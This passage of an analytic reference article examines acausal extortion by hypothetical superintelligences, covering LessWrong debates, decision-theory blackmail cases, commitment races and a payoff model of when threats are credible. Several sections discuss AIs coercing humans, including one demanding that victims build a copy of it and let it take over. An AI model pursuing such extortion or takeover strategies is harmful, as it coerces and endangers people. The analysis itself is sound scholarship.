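The rise in compliance has to come from the follow-through, however. People's fear of the idea might make them more likely to comply, but a bluffer benefits from that fear as much as a committed threatener does. If targets can't tell the two apart at all, following through adds nothing to compliance and isn't worth any resources. If they can tell them apart even slightly, inflicting the harm might be worthwhile when it takes few enough resources. The bluffing argument therefore requires humans to be so bad at detecting a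 bluff that following through isn't worth even a very small use of resources, which is a stronger claim than that they understand superintelligences badly.

Raemon thinks that humans are in that position. Raemon says that making a specific conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, not just vaguely imagining it, and guesses that this would take a brain at least the size of a planet. A commenter adds that understanding an unusual decision theory, even deeply, is different from making decisions by it. A person may therefore follow every step of the argument for complying without their choices depending on it. Another commenter, however, holds that nobody has a direct argument that settles the question.

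Raemon wrote the FAQ because about once a month a new user posts about this fear, and explanations rarely seem to help for long. In *Is acausal extortion possible*, a user who admitted to being caught in such a loop said that knowing this didn't help, and asked for concrete arguments. Raemon advises attending to sleep, exercise and friends, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the worry persists, since further analysis tends to feed it. Raemon also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about threats, though their lack of worry doesn't refute the argument.

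### Opposed threateners

Even if some small chance of real harm remains, the target has to work out which act would reduce it. The LessWrong user Interstice, replying to Horosphere's question, argued that people have no idea what a future threatener would want from them. Rival AIs might make opposite demands, and future humans might simulate vast numbers of past people and reward or punish them for having helped the threatening AIs. Interstice added that this ignorance also removes the threatener's motive for making the threat, because a threat can't influence people in the intended direction if they don't know what is demanded.

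Suppose AI A would harm people who refuse to help create it, and AI B would harm people who helped A. Someone deciding whether to help A would lose 10 units of welfare by helping, and 1,000 if either AI harmed them. They think A is 3% likely to harm them if they refuse. Their best choice then depends on how likely B is to harm them if they help A.

| Chance of harm from B | Average cost of helping A | Average cost of refusing A | Better choice |
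|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 | Help |
| 1% | 20 | 30 | Help |
| 2.5% | 35 | 30 | Refuse |
| 4% | 50 | 30 | Refuse |

The target does better to help only if A's threat is more probable than B's by over one percentage point, which is the loss from helping divided by the harm. Refusing can therefore be right even when A's threat is more probable. A greater harm shrinks this margin. If each AI would inflict a harm of 100,000, the margin is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the right choice depends almost entirely on which threat is more probable. When the two probabilities are close, nobody has evidence precise enough to show which is larger. Raising the harm therefore makes a rival threat matter more, even though it would make a single threat more effective.

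### The comparison with Pascal's wager

This is close to a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that a person should bet on God's existence because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. Critics answer that other gods are possible, including one who punishes people for believing on those grounds.

Another person who answered Horosphere's question applied the objection to superintelligences that nobody ever builds. They argued that countless such agents are conceivable and would respond to a person's acts in every sort of way. Each deserves only a little of the person's concern, and someone who considered them all would behave normally. Horosphere replied, much as to Pascal's mugging, that people will probably build a superintelligence and that it will probably want to exist.

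Horosphere didn't expect to be able to prevent the AI's creation. The critic pointed out that a person who can't affect whether a threatening AI comes to exist also can't affect its reasons for threatening them. Horosphere answered that an AI certain to exist in this world might still want to exist in a larger share of all possible worlds. This answer creates a new problem, because it requires the AI to value worlds it already knows it isn't in, and to treat one person's choice here as settling what similar people do in those worlds. A threat that depended only on events in this world would need neither assumption.

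Someone else supported the objection with a calculation. If each side has 10¹⁰⁰ possible partners or threateners to consider, each one gets so little weight that the expected gain from thinking about it is worth less than the energy used. Horosphere replied that this weights all the possibilities equally, although a superintelligence built on Earth would share a planet with its targets and could learn a great deal about them. The critic accepted that such an AI would have a causal connection to its targets, but said the calculation concerned agents with no such connection. The calculation is therefore an argument against worrying about threats from other universes, and has little bearing on Roko's case.

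### Whether the probabilities cancel

Horosphere gives two reasons for thinking A's threat more probable than B's. First, the original argument is much better known, so it may serve as a focal point, Schelling's term for an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Second, the AIs that humans might build come from a narrow part of the range of possible minds, so few of them would have an exact opposite. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water would be unlikely to face one that wanted the exact reverse.

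Interstice answered that an idea's fame among humans has very little effect on which AI they build. Horosphere agreed, but thought the idea's fame might still affect what that AI does. Interstice's case is stronger on the second reason, because a rival doesn't need opposite goals. If two AIs can't both control the future, anything that makes one more likely to control it makes the other less likely to, so the other has a reason to discourage it even if both want to build planets.

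Horosphere suggested that an AI might regard a slightly different version of itself as almost the same being, and so hardly a rival. Interstice replied that neither version would then have much reason to threaten anyone over which of them came to exist. Horosphere answered that even a tiny change in the chance of controlling a universe might matter to an AI, and Interstice pointed out that it would matter to the rival as well. The exchange shows that a threat worth making usually gives someone else a motive for a counter-threat. It doesn't show that the threat and counter-threat are equally likely, so at most it establishes that the target has no good estimate of the difference.

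In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also suggested that a second, friendly AI would probably cancel out the effects of anyone giving in to real blackmail. If the threatener expected this, it would expect to gain nothing from compliance and would have no reason to threaten. The target wouldn't have to guess at anyone's demands for this to work, but a friendly AI would have to exist and be able to reverse what the target did. It could hardly do that if the target's help had already put the threatener in control.

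### Whether threateners could agree on a demand

Horosphere thought AIs without human values could form a coalition instead of competing with one another, since all of them would gladly accept human suffering in exchange for existing in more worlds. Together they could outbid the few AIs that cared about people. Interstice saw no reason for them to be natural allies, because they would differ from one another as much as from AIs with human-like values. Interstice also guessed that AIs with human-like values might be the largest single group, since designers aim for those values and failed attempts would produce many different ones.

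Both could be right about the numbers. If 10% of possible AIs had human-like values and the other 90% were divided among a thousand kinds of goal, the human-like group would be by far the largest but still a small minority. Whether the other groups could unite again depends on how superintelligences would bargain.

The people building AI face a coordination problem. In a popular version of the argument, each person helps build a threatening AI for fear that others will build it anyway and that they will then be among those it harms. A critic on LessWrong noted that this fear makes sense only if people expect one another to build that particular kind of AI. They would first have to settle on an odd and menacing design over all others, including ones that threaten nobody. It is hard to see how they would when most of them would prefer that nobody built it.

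### Norms among distant civilisations

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about how programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other. Critch thinks stories about a single distant trading partner are misleading. He expects civilisations that never meet to reach agreements mostly through arguments and proofs, which need fewer resources than simulations. A civilisation would have very many potential partners, so it would do better to work out what they broadly value than to bargain with one of them. Civilisations could also agree on norms and enforce them by refusing certain kinds of trade.

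Critch thinks many of these norms would resemble ordinary human ones, and that moral philosophers have long been working towards them without describing their work that way. His main examples concern respect for boundaries. People should ask for consent before entering someone's home, and a civilisation should ask before sending copies of itself into another's territory. Such a norm would presumably also count against harming people to control them.

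The effect of such a norm depends on what it penalises. Suppose other civilisations withhold cooperation worth 60 from any agent that follows through on a threat. In the running example, that raises the threatener's loss after a refusal from 5 to 65, so the threat is worth making only if more than about 57% of targets comply, instead of 9%. But a threatener whose targets always complied would never face the penalty. To deter that threatener, the norm would have to penalise the threat itself, as the archduke in Armstrong's example does when he promises to harm the baron for threatening the countess at all.

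The norm also might not protect humans. Horosphere suspects that it would exclude minds like those of humans. One possible answer is that every superintelligence has a reason to support a norm that protects everyone, because some greater mind might exclude it in the same way. Horosphere finds it unclear whether a superintelligence would have that worry. A reader of Critch's essay added that agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them, and that humanity's treatment of animals might already count against it. Another reader pointed out that many of the parties could be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, with values that are hard to guess.

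Raemon compares humanity among such civilisations to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not, who have their own laws and relationships. Critch himself strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

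## The case that a firm refusal removes the reason to threaten

The bluffing argument is about what a threatener would do after its target refused, but another argument starts with whether it would make a threat at all. If the threatener can predict that the target will refuse whatever it threatens, a threat would gain it nothing and following through would lose it 5, so it has no reason to threaten. A target that always refuses also doesn't need to find out whether the threatener is bluffing.

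### Refusal as a policy

In Armstrong's model, the baron chose a policy and the countess took it as given. The argument from refusal reverses their positions. The target fixes its policy first, and the threatener predicts that policy and makes its best reply. With the payoffs of the running example, the target's choice looks like this:

| Target's policy | Threatener's best reply | Threatener gets | Target gets |
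|---|---|---|---|
| Comply if harm would follow a refusal | Harm only after a refusal | 50 | −10 |
| Always refuse | Never harm | 0 | 0 |

The target prefers 0 to −10, so it chooses to refuse. It leaves the harm of 100 out of the comparison because a threatener that foresees the refusal never inflicts that harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described this answer to threats in 1984. He imagined a world where everyone can see everyone else's dispositions and some people always carry out their threats. These people could enslave the rest by threatening mutual destruction. Parfit proposed becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who visibly ignores threats even when doing so is worse for them.

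The refusal doesn't have to be absolute, but it has to be firmer when the threatener loses less by carrying out the threat. In the running example, a committed threatener has no reason to threaten a target that gives in less than one time in 11. If the threatener lost only 0.01 by following through, a target that gave in more than about one time in 5,000 would be worth threatening.

The threatener must also be able to tell who would refuse. Suppose that 20% of targets would comply, 80% would refuse, and the threatener can't distinguish them. Threatening everyone earns it 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 per target on average, so it makes the threats and harms those who refuse. An individual's refusal therefore protects that individual only if the threatener can foresee it, although threats would gain nothing if every target refused. This argument depends on how well the superintelligence can model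 humans, whereas the bluffing argument depended on how well humans can model the superintelligence. The superintelligence would presumably be much better at modeling humans than they would be at modeling it.

### Blackmail by a predictor

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with two cases that Soares and Benja Fallenstein had described in 2015. In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. The target then receives a letter demanding the money.

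Causal decision theory recommends paying, because the program is already running and the target can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory also recommends paying, because learning that one had paid would be much better news than learning that one hadn't. The blackmailer can foresee both responses, so she can safely blackmail agents who follow either theory. Such agents would gladly pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before she made her prediction.

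Under functional decision theory, the target should refuse to pay, even after receiving the letter. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the target's decision procedure would respond to the letter by paying. A target who would pay therefore loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses nothing. Because the program runs by itself, the blackmailer can't bluff, so the case tests only the target's side of the dispute.

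Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and the theory still recommends it. Above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000, and the theory recommends paying. (They print 0.011% as an error rate at which the target pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) In the running example, the limit is 10%. This limit is d/h, the same ratio as the threshold for complying, but it applies to the chance that the threatener misjudges the target.

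In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 if the target refused and gain only $1,000 if it paid, so she has to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before she starts. A superintelligence that could do harm at little loss to itself would need far less certainty.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the other case, XOR Blackmail, against evidential decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

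- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing because paying can't remove termites. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, on the grounds that her policy affects only when the letter arrives. If 1% of houses have termites, homeowners who would pay receive the letter in the 99% of cases where they have none. They pay an average of $990, on top of the same average termite damage as refusers.

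A variant of Newcomb's problem in the same paper is more relevant to threats than XOR Blackmail, whose predictor doesn't threaten to do anything. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who bases its forecast only on eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Functional decision theory then recommends that a blue-eyed agent take both, since its decision has no bearing on the forecast. Similarly, a threatener might threaten all humans because humans usually give in. An individual human's refusal would then do nothing to prevent the threat, so the theory would no longer recommend refusing.

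### Refusing a threat that has already come

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds it absurd to advise refusal to someone who already faces the threat. He imagines a person who can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks this person should obviously pay. Even if blackmailers usually leave refusers alone, this one hasn't, and the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

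Two of Schwarz's assumptions make the objection harder to answer. He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so one can't reply that a firm refuser would never receive a demand. He also assumes that the victim is certain nothing similar will happen again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers.

Suppose a threatener in the running example mistakes 2% of refusers for compliers. Out of 1,000 refusers, it threatens and harms 20, who lose 100 each, or 2,000 in total. If the same 1,000 people had been willing to comply, it would have threatened them all, and they would have lost 10 each, or 10,000 in total. Refusers therefore lose an average of 2, compared with 10 for compliers, although each of the 20 who were harmed could have lost only 10 by giving in.

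Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents often do better on average if they follow functional decision theory, but he denies that this makes their choices rational. He would judge a theory by how well its agents do in the decisions they face, regardless of how they came to face them. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

In the comments on Schwarz's post, a reader named James objected that functional decision theory would often recommend paying the $1. If the secret would cost the victim $100,000, for example, the theory recommends refusing only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz replied that he needs only one possible case in which the theory recommends refusing. Schwarz's objection still holds, but its most striking form concerns very rare mistakes by the blackmailer.

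Another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, was that victims can't assume the threat they face is real. A blackmailer who predicts someone in detail has to work out how that person would respond to a demand, so the person considering the demand might exist only in that prediction. If they refuse, the blackmailer never makes the real demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The argument from dxu has some force against a threatener that runs copies of its targets, if the copies can't tell what they are, but much less against one that relies on general knowledge of how people behave.

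An agent can also become a refuser without following functional decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving it enough pride that it would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit. In the running example, the target loses 90 more by refusing a committed threatener than by complying, so a target that valued its defiance at more than 90 would refuse even if it followed causal decision theory. Defenders of functional decision theory object that this changes the problem instead of solving it. But any refusal the threatener can foresee deters it, whatever the reason.

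Parfit had taken a position between the two sides. He imagined two people on an island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day his former master forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit concluded that the victim had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but was irrational to ignore that threat.

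### Committing first

Parfit's victim could free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer only because his master had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change. The victim would have gained nothing by changing if the master had already committed himself to setting off the bomb even against a threat-ignorer.

Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a LessWrong post about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who might give in and wouldn't retaliate, and "cowards" because they usually give in to credible threats. Each therefore gains by making a commitment that the other will take as given. In the running example, the outcome depends on who commits to a policy first.

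| Order of commitment | Threatener's policy | Target's policy | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first; threatener responds | Never harm | Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Threatener first; target responds | Harm after a refusal | Comply | 50 | −10 |
| Each commits without knowing the other's policy | Harm after a refusal | Always refuse | −5 | −100 |

If both agents rush to commit, they get the worst outcome for both. Which agent commits first depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. Bob comes into existence after Alice, but he could still settle on harming refusers before considering whether she is one. If Alice reads this in his code before she has settled on a policy, she does better to comply. But she could equally well settle on refusing before she reads it.

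Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study a formal version in which agents hand their strategies to programs that can respond to one another and that nobody can change afterwards. In one example, a player holds a coin and an opponent can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the player keeps the coin because the threat is empty. The opponent gets the coin if it alone can commit. They also find that if an agent has a successful attack of this kind, giving another agent the final commitment can't undo it. A target that decides to refuse only after the threatener has committed is therefore too late.

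A threatener that commits first can also threaten to punish the target for making a commitment of its own. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a new British prime minister who must leave secret orders for submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. Spies report that an enemy will strike if the orders call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on an attack, while forbidding it would leave Britain undefended.

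Functional decision theory doesn't settle who should give way. If a threatener would harm refusers whatever it had predicted about them, refusing wouldn't make the threat less likely, and the theory would recommend complying. But a threatener that foresaw this would have a reason to become that stubborn. Its threat would then depend on a prediction that the target would give in, and the theory recommends refusing such threats. The target therefore has to know whether the threatener adopted its policy because of how it expected the target to respond, and the threatener's code might not show this.

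Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect such commitments from AIs even though ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. An AI could commit itself by rewriting its code, other agents could verify the commitment more easily, and some AIs might have little to fear from retaliation. But he describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

### Giving no reward for committing early

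Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into races to commit first. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the proposer thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player has committed to rejecting less than $6. As the proposer, Yudkowsky would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then expect a little less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier wouldn't help, because the probability depends only on the size of the demand.

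The equivalent in the running example is to give in less than one time in 11, so that the threatener has nothing to gain by committing to a threat. But if a threatener commits anyway, the target would suffer the harm more than ten times out of 11.

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky, and said this was why he had limited his claim to consequentialists. He expected truly rational agents to handle these situations well. He was less confident about the AIs people will build, because under standard theories of rationality, an agent should make its best reply to whatever the others do. An AI might also pick up bad ideas from its surroundings early on and commit itself before it knew better. He later added that threats become unattractive if enough other agents refuse them, since a bully then wastes resources and may provoke the others to gang up on it.

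He also pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. In that example, others protect the people who give in by punishing the threatener. Wei Dai, who was less sure that commitment races have a good solution even in theory, doubted that the comparison extends to superintelligences. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working and prevent them from rebelling. A superintelligence could avoid this by demanding that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

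Yudkowsky agreed in his reply to Dai that there was a basic problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had described properties that a solution should have but had no way to derive one from first principles.

### Beliefs held before any evidence

Martín Soto, another participant in the discussion, asked why most superintelligences would adopt a rule like Yudkowsky's. The rule looks attractive to an agent that expects others to adapt to it. But an opponent could adopt its own rule of punishing other players more the further their idea of a fair split is from the one it prefers. A player that adapted to this rule would take on the opponent's idea of fairness. An agent choosing between the two approaches has to guess whether others will adapt to it or expect it to adapt to them. Soto argued that the answer depends on what the agent believes before it has learned anything about the others.

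The running example shows how this can go wrong even if both agents choose their policies in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends. Suppose the threatener believes that 80% of targets will refuse whatever happens. Committing to harm refusers is then worth 6 to it on average, as before, so it commits. The target believes that only 5% of threateners have made this commitment and that the rest threaten only those who would give in. It therefore expects to lose 5 on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so it commits to refusing. When the two meet, the threatener gets −5 and the target gets −100, although each chose the best policy given its beliefs.

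With different prior beliefs, the same agents would have avoided the conflict. A threatener that thought 95% of targets were firm refusers would expect to lose 2.25 by committing, so it wouldn't commit. A target that thought 15% of threateners were committed would comply. Either agent could learn more before deciding, but if others know it will adapt to what it learns, they have a reason to commit against it.

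Whether a threatener commits also depends on how much it would lose by following through. In the running example it would lose only 5, far less than the target, so it expects to gain by committing unless it thinks more than 91% of targets are firm refusers. If it would lose 80 instead, it would commit only if it thought fewer than about 38% were. One commenter who shared Soto's concern still expected such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to take the risk.

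Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would compete to reason one level further than each other. He expected them to find policies that reward neither side for trying, and said a player could refuse to give way to an opponent that did try. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy, but he thought the principle behind it was itself a view about fairness, which other superintelligences might not share. Yudkowsky's argument gives a threatener a reason to avoid commitment races if it expects to meet agents who reason like him, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would start out expecting this.

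### Where a hard bargain becomes a threat

An agent that wants to refuse threats needs a way to recognise them. If it refused whenever someone pressured it to give something up, it would turn down ordinary trades, in which either side may walk away if the price isn't good enough. Kokotajlo suggested building an AI with a test for whether someone is exploiting it. He noted that a capable opponent might find demands that exploit the AI but still pass the test.

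Schelling's definition of a threat is too broad for this purpose, because it also covers walking away from a profitable deal. *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds the condition that giving in must leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat. This condition gives a clear answer in the running example, because the target would have got 0 if the threatener had left it alone.

The ultimatum game is a less clear case. Suppose the responder demands $5 or $6 of the $10 and will reject any smaller offer. If the proposer gives in, it keeps $5 or $4. Whether that leaves the proposer worse off depends on what would have happened without the demand.

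| What would have happened without the demand | Proposer would have had | Is demanding $5 extortion? | Is demanding $6 extortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responder would have accepted $1 | $9 | Yes | Yes |
| They would have split the money evenly | $5 | No | Yes |
| They would have made no deal | $0 | No | No |

The definition gives the answer most people would expect only if the even split is the baseline. But an agent that knows which split to use as the baseline has already decided what is fair, which is what the two players disagree about.

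Kokotajlo gives an example in which such a disagreement leads to war. Two AIs each alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard ways of choosing a fair agreement, but they can give different answers. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, in this case two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33.

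If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50. Each thinks its own demand is fair and the other's is bullying. If both have a policy of never giving in to bullies, they are committed to fight, although neither set out to threaten anyone.

Yudkowsky's method would make the disagreement less destructive. B would accept A's demand for 67 slightly less than 75% of the time, so A would expect just under 50 and would gain nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. They would fail to agree about a quarter of the time. But this assumes they walk away when they fail to agree, whereas the AIs in Kokotajlo's example have also committed to punishing each other.

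## How accurate the target's model must be

Most of the examples so far have been extreme cases. Alice reads Bob's code exactly, while the human in the bluffing argument can't tell a committed threatener from a bluffer at all. Most models would fall somewhere between, so a target would sometimes mistake a committed threatener for a bluffer, or a bluffer for a committed threatener. A model's fidelity is how well it lets the target tell the two apart. If fidelity is too low, a threatener has no reason to commit, and a target who understands this has no reason to comply.

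### A model that makes mistakes

A small model, made up for this reference as an illustration, shows how much fidelity is enough. The threatener first decides whether to be committed or to bluff. The target can't see the decision, but its model of the threatener gives a verdict, either "committed" or "bluffer". The target then complies or refuses. Both sides know the payoffs and how often the model errs. The payoffs are those of the running example (g = 50, k = 5, d = 10, h = 100), with three new quantities:

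- α, the probability that the verdict is "committed" when the threatener is committed
- β, the probability that the verdict is "committed" when the threatener is bluffing
- ε, the cost of being committed, which the threatener bears even if the target complies

The loss ε might come from the threatener irreversibly altering its own code or tying up a stake. It is separate from k, which the threatener loses only when it follows through.

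Let α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and ε = 1, and suppose the target acts on the verdict, complying after "committed" and refusing after "bluffer". A committed threatener then gains 50 nine times in ten, loses 5 the remaining time and always pays 1, which comes to 45 − 0.5 − 1 = 43.5. A bluffer gains 50 one time in ten, or 5 on average. In general, the committed threatener gets αg − (1 − α)k − ε and the bluffer gets βg, so being committed is worthwhile if

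(α − β)g ≥ (1 − α)k + ε.

The left side is what the threatener gains from the extra compliance that commitment brings. The right side is what it loses by committing, including losses from having to follow through when the target mistakes it for a bluffer. Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 1.5.

If the condition fails, no other response by the target can make commitment worthwhile. If the target complied whatever the verdict, commitment would bring no extra compliance and would leave the threatener worse off by ε. If the target complied only some of the time after "bluffer", the advantage of commitment would lie between that loss and its value when the target follows the verdict exactly. Refusing some of the time after "committed" would only make commitment less attractive. So as long as ε is positive, threats can work in equilibrium only if the condition holds.

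The model applies to a threatener that follows causal decision theory if the threatener can commit itself before the target forms its prediction. It applies to a threatener that follows a logical decision theory even if the prediction came first. The difference α − β then measures how much the target's prediction depends on the policy the threatener chooses.

### Why the threatener sometimes bluffs

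Even when the condition holds, the threatener can't always be committed. If it were, a target who understood this would know that every "bluffer" verdict was a mistake, so it would comply regardless of the verdict. The threatener could then save 1 by bluffing. But if it always bluffed, the target would always refuse. The threatener must therefore commit in some cases and bluff in others, unpredictably. An equilibrium in which at least one side randomises is called a mixed equilibrium.

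With the numbers above, the threatener is committed half the time, so of 1,000 threateners, 500 are committed and 500 are bluffing. The target's model classifies 450 of each group correctly and 50 incorrectly. Of the 500 threateners it classifies as bluffers, 50 are actually committed. That is 10%, exactly the threshold d/h at which complying and refusing are equally good for the target. Of the 500 it classifies as committed, 90% are committed, so the target complies when it gets that result.

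The target also has to leave the threatener indifferent between being committed and bluffing. If the target refuses with probability r when its model classifies the threatener as a bluffer, the net benefit of commitment is r × (40 − 0.5) − 1, which is zero when r is 1/39.5, or about 2.5%. The target therefore complies about 97% of the time even when its model indicates a bluff.

The threatener's average payoff is about 48.9, whether or not it is committed. The target's is −10, the same as it would get by complying without consulting its model, and this doesn't subtract anything for building the model. The target refuses a committed threatener, which then inflicts the harm, in about one in 790 encounters.

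For any values of α and β, there is also an equilibrium in which no threatener is committed, every target refuses whatever the verdict, and both sides get 0. A threatener that deviated by committing itself would lose 6, and a target that deviated by complying would lose 10. A policy of firm refusal is meant to produce this outcome. The target would much prefer it, but can't reach it by changing its own behaviour after the threatener has chosen. Against a threatener that is committed half the time, a target that always refuses loses 50 on average.

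This example also has a third equilibrium, in which threats barely work. The threatener is committed only one time in 82. The target refuses after "bluffer" and complies only about 13% of the time after "committed". The threatener averages 0.67 and the target −1.22.

### Cheap punishment and good bluffing

The next table varies the model's accuracy and the threatener's costs. When the condition holds, the table shows the equilibrium in which threats work best. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for every target to refuse.

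| α | β | k | ε | (α − β)g | (1 − α)k + ε | How often committed | Compliance after "bluffer" | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 1.5 | 50% | 97% | 48.9 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 14% | 50% | 46.3 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 10% | 98% | 49.6 | −10 |
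| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows use the same very poor model, which labels a committed threatener "committed" 60% of the time and a bluffer 59% of the time. At the original costs, this isn't accurate enough to support the threat. When following through and being committed each cost a hundredth as much, it supports a threat that almost always succeeds. A superintelligence might find both costs trivial compared with what it stood to gain. If each were a millionth of g, a gap of two in a million between α and β would be enough.

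But the last row shows that some gap between α and β must remain. When they are equal, commitment brings no extra compliance, so it isn't worthwhile while ε is positive, however small the cost. The bluffing argument amounts to the claim that humans who model a superintelligence are in this row, or close enough to it that the condition still fails.

The second row applies to a superintelligence that is good at bluffing. With α still at 0.9 and the first row's costs, the condition holds until β reaches 0.87, where the threatener still averages 43.5. If it became slightly better at imitating commitment, its targets would have no reason to believe any threat, and it would get nothing. A perfect bluffer therefore can't profitably threaten a target who knows how well it bluffs. Sincerely deciding to follow through wouldn't help, because the target would reach the same verdict either way. The superintelligence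 would have to make itself easier to read, so that targets could detect a bluff.

Neither d nor h appears in the condition, so threatening greater harm doesn't make up for a poor model. Raising h from 100 to 1,000 in the first row lowers the target's threshold to 1%, and the threatener then has to be committed only one time in 12 instead of half the time, but it still needs the same gap between α and β. This result depends on the threatener being committed only when commitment benefits it. If the target thought there was a 1% chance that the threatener would follow through for an unrelated reason, such as a taste for revenge, a harm greater than 1,000 would make the target comply, whatever its model predicted.

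### A threat that nobody refuses

The conclusion that some fidelity is always needed depends on ε being positive. Suppose ε is zero and α = β, so the target's model is useless. If the threatener is always committed and the target always complies, the threatener gets 50. Neither has a reason to change, because the threatener would also get 50 by bluffing and the target would lose 100 by refusing. The threat works even though the target has learned nothing about this threatener from its model.

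This is the equilibrium that von Neumann's method produced in the single-stage game, and it lasts for the same reason. The threatener never loses k when everyone obeys the threat.

However, the threatener gains nothing by staying committed in this equilibrium. If commitment reduced the threatener's payoff by even 0.01, bluffing would be worth 50 and commitment 49.99. The threatener would then bluff, and a target who could foresee this would refuse.

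A few firm refusers have the same effect as a positive ε, even for a threatener that follows a logical decision theory and might lose nothing just by adopting a policy. If 2% of targets refuse whatever their models predict, and the threatener can't tell which ones, a committed threatener loses 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 per encounter on average, even if everyone else complies. Committing is then worthwhile only if the other targets' models are accurate enough to make up for that loss. If 90% refuse, even a model with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 isn't accurate enough, because the committed threatener would gain an extra 4 per encounter on average from the remaining 10% and lose about 4.55 by following through.

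### Bagwell's result

Economists found a similar problem in markets. In the usual theory, a firm that commits to a large output before its rival chooses can force the rival to produce less. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that such theories assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

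*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives a version with simple payoffs. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and the follower then chooses a small or a moderate one. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower: small | Follower: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: moderate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader chooses the large output, the follower responds with a small one, and the leader gets 2. If they choose simultaneously, the leader does better with the moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this, so each gets 1.

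Now suppose the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen the large output, it treats any report of a moderate output as an error and gives way anyway. The leader could then switch to the moderate output and get 3. Certainty about the large output therefore undermines itself, just as certainty that a threatener is committed does. In the only equilibrium without randomising (a pure-strategy equilibrium), both firms choose moderate outputs, even if the information is wrong only one time in a billion.

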